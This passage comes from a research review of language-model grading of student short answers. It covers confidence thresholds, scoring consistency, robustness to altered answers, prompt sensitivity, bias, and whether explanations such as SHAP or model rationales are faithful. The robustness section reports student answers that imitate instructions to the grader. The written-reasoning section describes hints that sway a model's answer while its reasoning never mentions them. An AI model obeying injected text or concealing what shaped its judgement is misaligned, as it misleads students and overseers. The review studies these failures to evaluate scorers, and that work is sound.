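Their results are grouped by the expert's score, but a program would have to sort answers by its own score. If an answer meets seven criteria and the model wrongly credits two more, the machine score is 9, the answer counts as clear, and no person looks at it. Treating a clear answer as unclear is less harmful. If a model gives 5 points to an answer worth 0, as Claude did on the anaemia question, a person will see the answer and correct the score, though this takes some time. Whether the proposal is safe depends on how often a machine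 score of 0 or 10 is right, which the averages in the table do not show.

Other systems sort answers by estimated confidence. The estimates should be calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the scores given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tests confidence estimates on SciEntsBank, Beetle and a set of chemistry answers, and concludes that asking the model how confident it is works well enough to be practical. A developer then has to choose a cut-off. According to *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), Funayama and colleagues used human-scored answers to find a cut-off that kept machine errors within a set limit, and sent every answer below it to a person.

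With this kind of sorting, *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) could automatically score between 35 and 65 per cent of the answers in three data sets with a QWK of at least 0.80. QWK was 0.35 higher for the accepted answers than for the rejected ones. Part of that difference may arise because QWK depends on how scores are distributed, and the accepted answers may be mostly very good or very bad.

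Deng and colleagues measured their model's confidence by running it ten times on each answer, and accepted a label only if enough runs agreed. With two labels, requiring near unanimity instead of a bare majority raised accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent but reduced the share of answers scored automatically from 98 to 86 per cent. With five labels, the same change raised accuracy from 59 to 64 per cent and reduced the share scored automatically from 93 to 54 per cent.

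These figures imply that, with five labels, about 53 per cent of the additional answers sent to people already had the right label. More than a third of the answers on which the runs agreed still had the wrong label. Labels were more likely to be right when the runs agreed, but not by enough for the remaining scores to be trusted.

### Scoring the same answer again

A model can repeat the same mistake in all ten runs, because consistency and accuracy are separate properties. If a scorer's average error on an answer is b and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent runs has this expected squared error:

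expected squared error = b² + s² / n

Suppose a model is half a point too strict on average and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Averaging ten runs lowers the expected squared error from 0.34 to 0.26, but no number of runs can bring it below 0.25. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, likewise reports that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate.

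Consistency statistics can also hide changes to individual scores. Zhao and Li calculated an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between answers are much larger than differences between runs. It was 0.935 for a single GPT run and 0.977 for the average of three, even though individual scores often changed between runs. The correlation was high because the typical change was only about one step of 0.2 on the scale, which hardly affects the ranking of 996 answers but can decide whether an answer just below the pass mark of 3 is marked right or wrong.

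Small changes between runs add up over a whole test. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam scripts four times on 28 criteria each. Any two runs agreed on 98.4 per cent of the decisions, and the average mark, about 15 out of 40, moved by less than 0.1 points. But with 28 criteria per script, the other 1.6 per cent amounts to nearly one changed decision for every two scripts. About 40 per cent of scripts varied by more than one point over the four runs, and 23 students passed in some runs and failed in others. Averaging the runs barely reduced the average error, which was 1.87 points, compared with 1.88 to 2.01 for single runs.

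Human graders are inconsistent too, so their consistency is a fairer standard for models than perfect agreement. Sidali and colleagues had three doctors grade 902 medical answers and then grade them again at least three months later. The doctors' QWKs with their own earlier scores were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98. Between two runs, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.93 and GPT-5 reached 0.85, both within the human range, but Mistral Pro reached only 0.36. GPT-5's agreement with the doctors' majority score was lower than its agreement between runs, at 0.77 to 0.79, which shows that a model can be more consistent than it is accurate.

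Unlike human graders, a model can suddenly start scoring differently because its provider has updated it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, replacing one version of a model with a newer one from the same family shifted essay scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale. The provider withdrew another version during the study. The suggested safeguard is to rescore a fixed set of answers at regular intervals, and rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. A programme that runs its own fine-tuned model can avoid the problem, because the weights stay the same until the programme changes them.

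### Changes to the answer

Another way to test a scorer is to alter an answer so that its correct score is known in advance. Nonsense should get 0, and a spelling mistake in a science answer should not lower the score. Early results were alarming. In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) trained two scorers on ASAP-SAS, one using hand-built features and the other a recurrent neural network. They gave both scorers 25,000 artificial answers, including random letters, random words and real answers with their words shuffled.

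The neural network agreed better with human raters on real answers than the feature-based scorer did (a QWK of 0.77 compared with 0.67). However, it gave 0 to only 53 per cent of the artificial nonsense answers, while the feature-based scorer gave 0 to 77 per cent.

The researchers could find out why the feature-based scorer failed because its features were readable. On item 2 it accepted more than 90 per cent of the random strings, including the "word" in the paper's title. That string contains letter pairs that also occur in good answers to this science item, such as "kg", the unit of mass, and "ns", which appears in words like "constant". Removing such features or adding nonsense to the training data made the scorers much harder to fool, but did not fully solve the problem and often reduced agreement on real answers.

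Both scorers are now old, and prompted models are far better at recognising an answer with no content. Deng and colleagues replaced student answers with uninformative words, with text that praised itself, and with text that imitated instructions to the grader. Their model rejected more than 90 per cent in every category. It also failed in a new way, sometimes responding to a single uninformative word by crediting the student with a full explanation that appeared only in the reference answer. The test replaced the whole answer each time, so it does not show how the model would score a weak but genuine answer with such text added.

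The same study found that replacing words with synonyms hurt accuracy more than typing errors or paraphrases did. However, the software that chose the synonyms often changed the meaning of the answer. In one example it turned a correct answer about a motor starting into one about an alarm going off, and the model was right to reject it. In another it produced a sentence so garbled that a person might have struggled with it too. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects the synonym software more than the scorer, and altered answers need a human check before they can serve as a test.

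In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) made more controlled changes. They work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test they studied. In this test, students describe how they would handle a workplace or classroom conflict. The answers average 54 words, similar to those in ASAP-SAS, but raters judge them on skills such as collaboration rather than scientific content. A hybrid system looks for relevant behaviours in the text and gives a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers and compared the new machine scores with the original average of 3.11.

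| Change to the answer | New average score |
|---|---|
| Answer repeated in full | 2.82 |
| Statement of the skill being tested added | 3.09 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30 per cent of characters altered | 2.98 |
| 50 per cent of characters altered | 1.70 |
| Rewritten at a reading level of grade 3 | 2.89 |
| Rewritten at a reading level of grade 13 | 3.22 |
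| Matched with a different question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77 per cent longer without raising the average score. By contrast, Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi that found that repeating an essay's text raised its score by 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Spelling errors had little effect until more than 30 per cent of the characters were wrong, by which point the text was barely legible.

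Two results are less reassuring than Walsh and Ivan suggest. They call the influence of reading level negligible, but they compare versions up to about six grades apart. The difference between the simplest and most complex versions was 0.33 points, although some of it may reflect content lost in the rewriting, since the simplest versions were also the shortest. An answer to the wrong question still earned 2.38 if it concerned the right skill. The scorer evidently gave credit for collaborative behaviour without fully checking that it addressed the situation described.

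All these figures are also averages, so a change of 0.01 could mean that no score moved, or that many rose and as many fell. The study also does not compare the hybrid design with a black-box scorer on the same answers, so it cannot show whether the design caused the good results.

### Changes to the instructions

Anyone who can edit the prompt of a prompted scorer can change its scores, a weakness that fine-tuned classifiers do not share. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using a 35-point university computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The answers were programs rather than short texts, so the results apply to school tests only by analogy. The comparison is unusually well controlled, because each model received the same question, rubric and reference solution, and only a short introduction varied. One version asked the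 model to be strict but fair. The other told it to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly.

Two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. With the harsh introduction, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost every student 0. Larger models were not clearly less affected. The leading commercial models were less affected, but they also became less accurate. For example, GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 points, slightly below the human difference, to 4.43, clearly above it.

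The damage came from the order to withhold credit, which contradicts a rubric that awards it, and not from the harsh tone. The results stayed bad when the researchers changed only the adjective and kept the other two sentences. When they kept the adjective and removed those sentences, results for the three models they tested changed by less than two points. Some of the lost marks therefore came from following a bad instruction rather than from failing to understand the answers. A teacher who adds such a sentence to discourage generous marking would still get useless scores.

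On a second exam, in machine learning, the same introduction made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. Most models had scored that exam too high, and the harsh wording happened to offset this. A prompt that improves agreement on one test can worsen it on another, so a programme has to check each change of wording against human scores for its own items. Fine-tuning was a more lasting remedy. After the researchers trained five smaller open models on about 3,900 graded examples from the two exams, harsh wording changed their average error by no more than 0.32 points.

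### Differences between groups of students

The most direct test for bias is to attach different descriptions of the student to the same text. Hardy gave ChatGPT a third-grader's story and asked for a score from 0 to 2 for spelling, punctuation and grammar. ChatGPT gave the story a 1 when the prompt described the student as White and a 0 when it described the student as Black. The feedback also differed, mentioning "several" errors in one version and "numerous" errors in the other.

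This is a single pair of outputs, produced on 1 May 2024 with the default settings of a chat program, but Hardy's abstract presents it as a demonstration of racial discrimination. If ChatGPT had given this story 0 half the time and 1 half the time regardless of the label, the White student would have scored higher in one pair in four. Only repeated runs with each label could separate bias from chance. Hardy replies that a teacher may also run the prompt only once. That is true, and a good reason to worry about consistency, but it does not identify the cause of the difference.

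Better evidence of the same kind exists for an older model, ChatGPT 3.5. Warr gave it identical writing samples with descriptions of eighth-grade students who differed in race, family income and type of school. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on language models in education, the scores changed with the descriptions, though the bias was subtle. Neither experiment covers a model in current use or short answers scored for content.

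A testing programme can also prevent this form of bias by leaving such descriptions out of the prompt, but it cannot remove signs of a student's background from the answer itself. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), by researchers at the University of Georgia and ETS, explains how a supervised scorer can learn to under-score students who are still learning English. Training minimises the total error over all answers, and few of the high-scoring answers come from English learners. The model therefore learns what a good answer looks like mainly from other students' phrasing, and gives too low a score to English learners who know as much but write differently. This can make the gap between the groups larger in the machine scores than in the human scores used for training. The researchers generated additional training answers to represent high-scoring English learners, which improved fairness about as much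 as adding real ones.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports no overall bias by gender, task or language of use in scorers for a French language test. But on essays where the human raters agreed only weakly, language of use explained up to 20 per cent of the variation in one measure of accuracy. An overall check can therefore miss a difference confined to such essays. The essays test language ability, so the result may not apply to science answers, where language should not count.

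Walsh and Ivan's findings on spelling may not apply to English learners. The study altered letters at random, whereas learners make systematic errors in vocabulary and grammar, and only 19 of its 318 students described their English as less than advanced.

Errors on partly correct answers can also produce unequal results without any bias against a group. Suppose 60 per cent of one group's answers to the smoking question deserve 5 points, compared with 20 per cent of another group's, and all the other answers deserve 10. With GPT-4o's error rates from the table, the scorer would misjudge an average of 1.5 criteria per answer in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Its error rates would be the same for equally good answers in both groups, so a check that compares students with the same true score would show no problem. The first group, which has more to learn, would still get less accurate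 feedback.

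## Explanations added to black-box scorers, and whether they are true

An explanation used as feedback only has to show what the answer lacks, but a student who contests a score needs the real reason for it. If the software gave 1 point because the answer was short, an explanation that the answer didn't mention a change of state would lead the student to argue about the wrong thing.

Kim and colleagues also considered the needs of test developers and the people who use test results. Developers look for faults in the scorer, such as bias against one group of students or lower accuracy when the scoring rules change. An explanation can show them which part to repair and which parts they could reuse for a new item. Officials who rely on the results rarely see individual answers, but they need evidence that the scorer covers the rubric's criteria.

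### Four requirements for an explanation

Kim and colleagues propose four requirements, which the item about water on a cold glass can illustrate:

- **Faithful.** The explanation describes the computation that produced the score. A scorer that gives a point for each of two ideas and displays the sum meets this requirement. A language model that gives a score and then writes a paragraph defending it does not, because the paragraph may have nothing to do with how the score arose.
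- **Grounded.** The scorer's features are things that a person can understand and find in the answer. "States that the water comes from the air" qualifies. A similarity of 0.83 between two lists of numbers, one for the student's answer and one for a model answer, does not.
- **Traceable.** The scorer works in separate steps, each with a defined job. Checking for each idea and then adding the points qualifies. A chart showing that "air" mattered more than "cold" does not, because it leaves out how the two combined into a score of 1.
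- **Interchangeable.** A person can carry out any step and replace its result. If the software overlooked the mention of air, a teacher can correct that finding and redo the sum. With a fine-tuned BERT, a teacher can only overrule the final score.

Kim and colleagues built their hybrid system, AnalyticScore, to meet all four. Few other systems come close to meeting them. In a 2023 US government contest for scoring open-ended mathematics answers, several entries were nearly as accurate as human raters, but none met the contest's criteria for interpretability.

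### Ways to explain a finished scorer

Most developers keep their black-box scorer and add an explanation afterwards. One common method highlights the words that most influenced the score. Some tools base the highlighting on attention weights, the numbers that control how much each word affects the model's representation of the others, but researchers dispute whether these weights show what the score depended on. A more direct method is to delete a word and score the answer again. If deleting "air" from an answer about where water came from lowers the score, the score depended on that word. This doesn't show that the scorer can recognize a correct explanation of the water's source, since a program that only searches for "air" would also lower the score.

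Feature importance gives each part of the answer a share of the score. The most widely used method, SHAP, relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a scorer gives an empty answer 0.2 points. It gives 1.0 to "The water is from the air" alone, 0.4 to "It gets on the glass because the glass is cold" alone, and 1.6 to both sentences together. The contribution of the sentence about air depends on which sentence comes first:

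- Added to an empty answer, it raises the score by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Added to the other sentence, it raises the score by 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2.

Its Shapley value is the average, 1.0. The same calculation gives the sentence about cold 0.4, and the two values add up to 1.4, the difference in score between the empty answer and the complete one. The values show how much each sentence affects the score, but not what in the sentence causes the effect.

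A third method fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the black box's scores. A surrogate that closely reproduces those scores can reveal general tendencies, but two very different procedures can produce the same scores. For example, if students who mention vapour also write longer answers, a surrogate that counts words might imitate a scorer that checks for mentions of vapour.

A rationale, a few sentences in which the language model justifies its score, is the easiest explanation to read but has the weakest link to the computation behind the score. The other methods all start from the scorer's behaviour, whereas a rationale is more text from the same model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports Sarkar's argument that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to any record of how it reached that answer. According to *Designing Reliable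 LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a rationale can fit the content of a student's answer and still hide the scorer's reliance on shortcuts.

### How well a simpler model can imitate the scorer

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, measured how closely surrogate models could reproduce a black-box scorer before using them to explain it. They used about 12,700 responses to each of three writing tasks from grades 6 and 8. Raters had given each response separate scores for Expression and for Conventions, such as grammar. The researchers fine-tuned a DeBERTa model for each trait on each task, and the six models agreed with the raters at a QWK of about 0.78 to 0.89.

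They then described each response with 61 readable features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and use of linking words. They used surrogate models to try to predict DeBERTa's score, rather than the rater's, from these features. The table shows R², the share of the variation in DeBERTa's scores that each surrogate reproduced.

| Surrogate | R² across the six models |
|---|---|
| Six groups of features chosen by the researchers | 0.33–0.57 |
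| Groups of features that tend to vary together | 0.26–0.55 |
| Up to eight statistically estimated factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest using the individual features | 0.81–0.95 |

The forest's lead is probably larger than it looks, because Hemenway and Wolfe tested it on new responses but tested the other surrogates on the responses used to fit them. But a random forest is hard to interpret. This one averages 100 decision trees, each up to ten questions deep, and a tree of that depth can have 1,024 end points. The simplest surrogates imitated DeBERTa poorly, and the forest, which imitated it well, needed its own explanation. The researchers used SHAP for this, so their importance figures describe a forest that imitates DeBERTa, which itself imitates human raters.

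Even with a high R², a surrogate can mispredict individual scores. The typical gap between surrogate and scorer is √(1 − R²) standard deviations, which is 0.22 at an R² of 0.95 and 0.44 at 0.81. A developer can therefore use a surrogate to learn about a scorer's general tendencies, but it is weak evidence in a dispute over one student's score.

A feature with a readable name may not measure what the name suggests. The leading feature for all six models was "cohesion strength", which combines the words shared by neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", also prominent throughout, rises with the number of sentences and reaches its maximum at five. Both features partly measure length, although their names suggest good writing. Another feature, labelled as average word frequency, was calculated from word length.

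Hemenway and Wolfe also checked whether the 15 most important features belonged to the rubric, after one researcher had matched features with rubric criteria. The matched features accounted for 90 to 95 per cent of the importance for Expression but only 12 to 18 per cent for Conventions. The low figure raises the worrying possibility that grammar scores depended mainly on length and cohesion, but it does not settle what the Conventions models measured, because the grammar features were crude and the matching may have missed legitimate links. The difference between the traits is also less dramatic than the percentages suggest, because the models for the two traits shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features, and cohesion counted as part of the rubric only for Expression.

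### Comparing a model's reasons with a person's

Researchers have also tested rationales by comparing them with human reasons. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) had Mixtral, an open-weight model, write the rules for scoring 12 middle school science items. One item asks what happens to particles of water and dye when a coated sweet falls into cold, warm or hot water. Another language model judged which of Mixtral's rules had the same meaning as the human rules. Mixtral then used each set of rules to score 100 answers per item.

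| Rules used for scoring | Match with human rules (F1) | Scoring accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing the rules for one other item | 0.58 | 49% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing the rules for 11 other items | 0.66 | 49% |
| The same, plus a human description of each score level | 0.75 | 55% |
| The same 11 items, plus up to five scored answers | 0.35 | 48% |
| Human rules | 1.00 | 50% |

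Mixtral wrote worse rules when it was given scored answers. Some, such as "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating", mention the subject without requiring any link between heat and motion. Wu and colleagues call these shortcuts, because a student could satisfy them with the right keywords. Some of the other mismatches were differences in wording. For an item about a ball, Mixtral wrote that air particles move slower when cooled, and the comparison counted this as wrong because the human rule was that they move faster when warmed.

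Wu and colleagues treat the model's rules as showing how it scores, but their experiment shows only which rules it can write. The accuracy figures give reason to doubt that the model followed the rules closely. Having some rules raised accuracy from 35 per cent, about the level of guessing on a three-level item, to around 50 per cent. Yet when the match with human rules fell from 0.66 to 0.35, accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The keyword rules may have been good enough for these answers, or the exact content of the rules may have had little effect on the scores. Researchers could test this by changing one rule at a time and checking whether the scores of the affected answers change.

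*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) examines the rationales given for individual scores. Thirty US college students each wrote an email in Chinese, and seven models and a certified rater scored the emails from 0 to 6. The researchers turned each rationale into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar each model's list was to the rater's. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

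| Model | QWK with the rater | Similarity when scores matched | Similarity when scores differed by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one answer) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

For six of the seven models Hua and colleagues tested, the model's rationales were more similar to the rater's when their scores differed by a point than when they matched. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that rationales were consistently more similar when the scores matched. Similarity did fall when scores differed by two points, but only four models had such cases, with two to four answers each. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater, with the highest QWK, but its rationales had a similarity of only 0.45. The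 most similar rationales came from o1, which had a middling QWK.

The measure may explain some of this, because two rationales can discuss the same topic in similar words and reach opposite verdicts. The researchers also removed all non-English characters before the comparison, including any Chinese phrases quoted as evidence. Even a model that repeated a rater's reasons word for word could have reached its score in another way.

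### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing something and checking whether the score changes. The closest example for rubric scoring uses lesson transcripts instead of student answers. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) had models rate the quality of teachers' feedback from 1 to 7 in transcripts of 15-minute segments of elementary mathematics lessons. They fine-tuned eight encoders and used SHAP to find the ten most influential sentences in each transcript. They also prompted nine open-weight decoders to rate the transcripts and, in a separate request, to list the ten sentences that mattered most.

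The researchers then removed the ten sentences one after another and had the same model rate the transcript each time. For six of the models, they also removed random sentences of similar length. The table gives the average fall in the rating for each sentence removed.

| Model | How it chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
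| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | Model's own list | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model's own list | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | Model's own list | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the lists from language models, but their average figures alone do not show this. Across all the models in the study, removing a chosen sentence lowered the rating by an average of 0.018 for the encoders and 0.017 for the decoders. The encoders' ratings varied much less between transcripts, so the same change means more for them, which favours SHAP. However, rises and falls cancel out in these averages, so a sentence with a strong effect in either direction can seem unimportant.

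Swapping the lists between encoders and decoders gave clearer evidence. Removing the sentences that SHAP had ranked highest for an encoder often immediately changed a decoder's rating too, whereas removing those ranked highest for a decoder had little effect on the encoders. The two kinds of list shared only one or two sentences out of ten. A decoder's list therefore seems to miss some sentences that influence its own rating.

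It is uncertain how far this applies to better scorers, because the models tested had learned very little about the quality of feedback. The fine-tuned encoders were off by 0.96 to 1.00 points on average, no better than giving every transcript the median rating, which would have been off by 0.96. The decoders did worse. Removing sentences also disrupts a conversation, and would disrupt a two-sentence science answer even more.

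### Written reasoning and hidden influences

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this order does not guarantee that the reasoning explains the answer. Researchers test whether it does by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question and then gets it again with a note that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The equivalent for a scorer would be a note in the prompt that another rater gave the answer 2 points.

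Models often fail this test. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint can shift a model's answers even when the written reasoning never mentions it. The hint might cause an obvious flaw in the argument, or it might slightly bias many sentences that each look reasonable. Such a slight bias would be very hard to detect in a scoring rationale, because every statement about the student's answer could be defensible.

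*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention the hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. Both are fair criticisms of a test that only searches for a mention, though the supporting experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For a student contesting a score, an omission can matter as much as a false statement. If a rationale accurately describes how the model weighed the answer but leaves out that the model had seen another rater's score, the student will not learn of the best ground for an appeal.

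*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests explanations without using hints. It estimates which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer and compares them with the concepts in the model's explanation. The paper reports several patterns of unfaithfulness in tests on three language models and two sets of questions. The same method could work for short answers. A researcher could remove the idea of vapour from a student's answer, then the idea of cold, and see whether the score changes most for the idea that the rationale emphasises.

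All of these experiments used general question-answering tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about scoring. *From Plausible to Actionable* also points out that a model's output varies between runs, so a single changed answer in any such test proves little, and that asking for an explanation can itself make the answers less accurate. A testing programme would therefore need to repeat each comparison many times, with the exact prompt it planned to use.

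### Whether human explanations are any more faithful

Human graders may not know exactly why they gave a score either. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, audited the explanations ten tutors gave for 400 gradings of 100 narrative essays. The tutors awarded marks on ten criteria, for a total of up to 40, and highlighted passages as evidence. The researchers devised a formula that reconstructs a score from the criteria and highlighted passages, then removed parts of the explanation and recalculated the score.

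Removing an important criterion, such as description, lowered the reconstructed score by about 25 per cent on average, while removing a minor one lowered it by less than 1 per cent. Removing highlighted passages had minimal effect. Talsania and colleagues infer that tutors may choose these passages to justify a mark they have already decided on.

The formula itself produces much of this result. For a criterion with n highlighted passages, on which the essay earned m out of M marks, it calculates:

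support = (1/n) × (n × m/M) = m/M

The number of highlighted passages cancels out of the formula, so a tutor who highlighted five gets the same value as one who highlighted only one. Removing a passage changes the value only if none remain, in which case the formula sets it to 0. The contrast between important and minor criteria is also partly circular, because the researchers sorted the criteria by how much removing them had mattered in an earlier analysis of the same gradings.

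A simpler calculation in the study avoids these problems. The numbers of passages highlighted for each criterion explained only 16 per cent of the variation in total marks. But tutors can highlight both strengths and weaknesses, so the counts need not follow the mark even if every highlighted passage influenced it. Talsania and colleagues caution that their analysis does not identify what caused the grades. Better support for their suspicion comes from psychological research they cite, in which Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgements.

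### The case for rationales that did not cause the score

A rationale may be true of the student's answer even if it does not describe how the model reached the score. A teacher can check a comment such as "You didn't mention that vapour turns to liquid" in a few seconds, and the student learns from it what to add. A rationale may therefore be adequate as feedback if it is accurate and relevant to the rubric.

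Some evidence suggests that feedback of this kind helps. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of mathematical proofs in which a GPT model identified the parts of the rubric that a student had missed, and the student received comments that people had written in advance for those parts. Students who used the system wrote proofs that scored 11 per cent better than those of students without it, although only about half said they were satisfied with it. This design also limits the model's errors in feedback to choosing unsuitable comments, because it cannot write its own.

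Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations*, found that science essays by 307 eighth-grade students improved after automated feedback on their content. The feedback came from a program called PyrEval, not from a language model's rationale, and comparing first and revised drafts cannot show whether the feedback or revision alone caused the improvement. Comments that a language model writes freely need more supervision. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that students in a graduate computer science course found such comments broadly helpful, but the instructor preferred to edit them first because they did not always reflect the aims of the assignment.

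Checking a rationale against the answer will catch invented content, but not a true comment that had no bearing on the score. Suppose a scorer gives answers lower scores for being brief, and each rationale correctly names something the answer lacks. Every rationale would pass the check, and students could learn from them, but a developer could read many of them without discovering the bias.

Rationales are therefore much better suited to feedback than to finding faults in the scorer. To find faults, developers can alter answers and see how the scores change. In an appeal, a rationale can point a person to the disputed part of the answer, but that person should score the answer afresh. If they judged only whether the rationale sounded reasonable, they could uphold a wrong score that had a plausible defence.

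### What explanations do to readers' trust

Explanations do not reliably make students trust a scorer. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*, tested a written account of how an essay scorer worked and a statement of its accuracy. Neither affected trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially how far it differed from the grade students had expected.

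Orgill and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 155 students in an introductory computing course, who explained in plain English what a piece of code does. GPT-4 graded their answers and gave written feedback. The researchers also told one group how the grader worked, how many real answers the developers had tested it on, and that it had been about as accurate as a person. On a scale from −2 to 2, these students rated its accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.59 in the other group. The higher rating is unsurprising given what they had been told, and they were no more willing to have it grade them on a test.

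*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports that explaining the SHAP mechanism to learners significantly increased their trust in an essay scorer. The three results do not necessarily conflict, because the researchers gave people different kinds of information and asked about different attitudes. Describing the system or its accuracy is different from explaining one student's score.

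More trust is an improvement only if the scores are accurate. *Walk the Talk?* warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make people overconfident in a model's decisions. In a 2023 experiment summarised by Orgill and colleagues, researchers deliberately had a grader make mistakes. Rejecting correct answers reduced learning for only some students, but accepting wrong answers reduced it more generally, because students seldom suspected a mistake in their favour. A convincing explanation for an undeserved point could make them even less likely to question it.

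## How transparent scorers compute a score

Kim and colleagues built the hybrid system AnalyticScore to meet their four requirements for an explanation. It uses a language model to label the ideas in an answer, then simple arithmetic to turn the labels into a score. Other designs divide the work differently, which affects which parts of a score a teacher can correct.

### How AnalyticScore labels an answer

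AnalyticScore first gives GPT-4.1 the question and 1,000 unscored student answers, with instructions to write 15 short statements that many students make and that set their answers apart from others. Each statement must be a claim, such as "The water comes from the air", and not a description like "explains where the water comes from". It must also contain only one idea, so "The water comes from the air because the glass is cold" would have to become two statements.

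The list can include common mistakes, such as "The water leaked through the glass". Kim and colleagues limited the list to 15 statements because a longer one is harder for a person to work through. The exception is item 7, the question about Rose, which has 15 statements for character traits and 15 for supporting details. Test developers can edit the list before they use it.

A language model then compares each answer with every statement and chooses one of three labels:

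- **2 (full):** the answer directly paraphrases the whole statement in clearly synonymous words.
- **1 (partial):** the answer directly paraphrases the main parts of the statement but not all of it.
- **0 (none):** the answer contains no direct paraphrase, although it may imply the statement.

The model does not judge whether the statement is true or whether the answer is good. An answer that only implies an idea gets the same label as one that never mentions it. This rule makes the labels easier to check but may be stricter than the rubric.

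The model writes a short explanation before giving each label, and the program discards the explanation. The program repeats the comparison until one label has come up three times. This takes three to seven runs, because the first six could produce each of the three labels twice. An answer to an item with 15 statements therefore needs 45 to 105 runs.

### How the labels become a score

The last step adds one weight for each statement:

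η = Σᵢ wᵢ,ₗ₍ᵢ₎

Here l(i) is the label for statement i, and w is the weight for that combination of statement and label. The program compares the sum η with a series of thresholds θ and gives score j if θⱼ ≤ η < θⱼ₊₁. This is ordinal logistic regression, a standard method for predicting ordered categories.

The system learns its weights and thresholds from human-scored answers, which it uses only during training. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds so that each answer's sum tends to fall in the range for its human score. An item with 15 statements and scores from 0 to 2 has 45 weights and two thresholds, few enough to print on one page.

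Suppose the item about water on a cold glass had only two statements, with these invented weights:

| Statement | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water comes from the air | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Water vapour turns to liquid on the cold glass | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The thresholds are 0.8 for a score of 1 and 1.8 for a score of 2. A student writes, "The water is from the air. The cold glass made it turn into drops." The language model labels the first statement full and the second partial, since the answer mentions neither vapour nor liquid. The sum is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, which falls between the two thresholds, so the student gets 1 point.

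A teacher may decide that "turn into drops" is a child's way of describing the change to liquid. Correcting the second label to full gives 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, and the score becomes 2. AnalyticScore's explanations show such alternatives under the words "if instead", so a reviewer can see which labels matter most. In this example, the only other single change that would affect the score is lowering the first label to none, which would leave a sum of 0.4 and a score of 0.

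The weights show which statements are associated with high human scores, whether or not the rubric gives credit for them. If strong students often mentioned that the day was warm, that statement could get a positive weight. A fine-tuned BERT could learn the same irrelevant pattern, but in AnalyticScore a developer can see the weight and remove the statement.

Adding weights cannot reproduce every rubric, however. On item 7, a supporting detail earns a point only if the student also names an acceptable trait. Suppose two acceptable traits have weights t₁ and t₂, a good detail has weight d, and absent statements have a weight of 0. The rubric then requires all of the following:

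- t₂ ≥ θ₁, because a trait alone earns 1 point;
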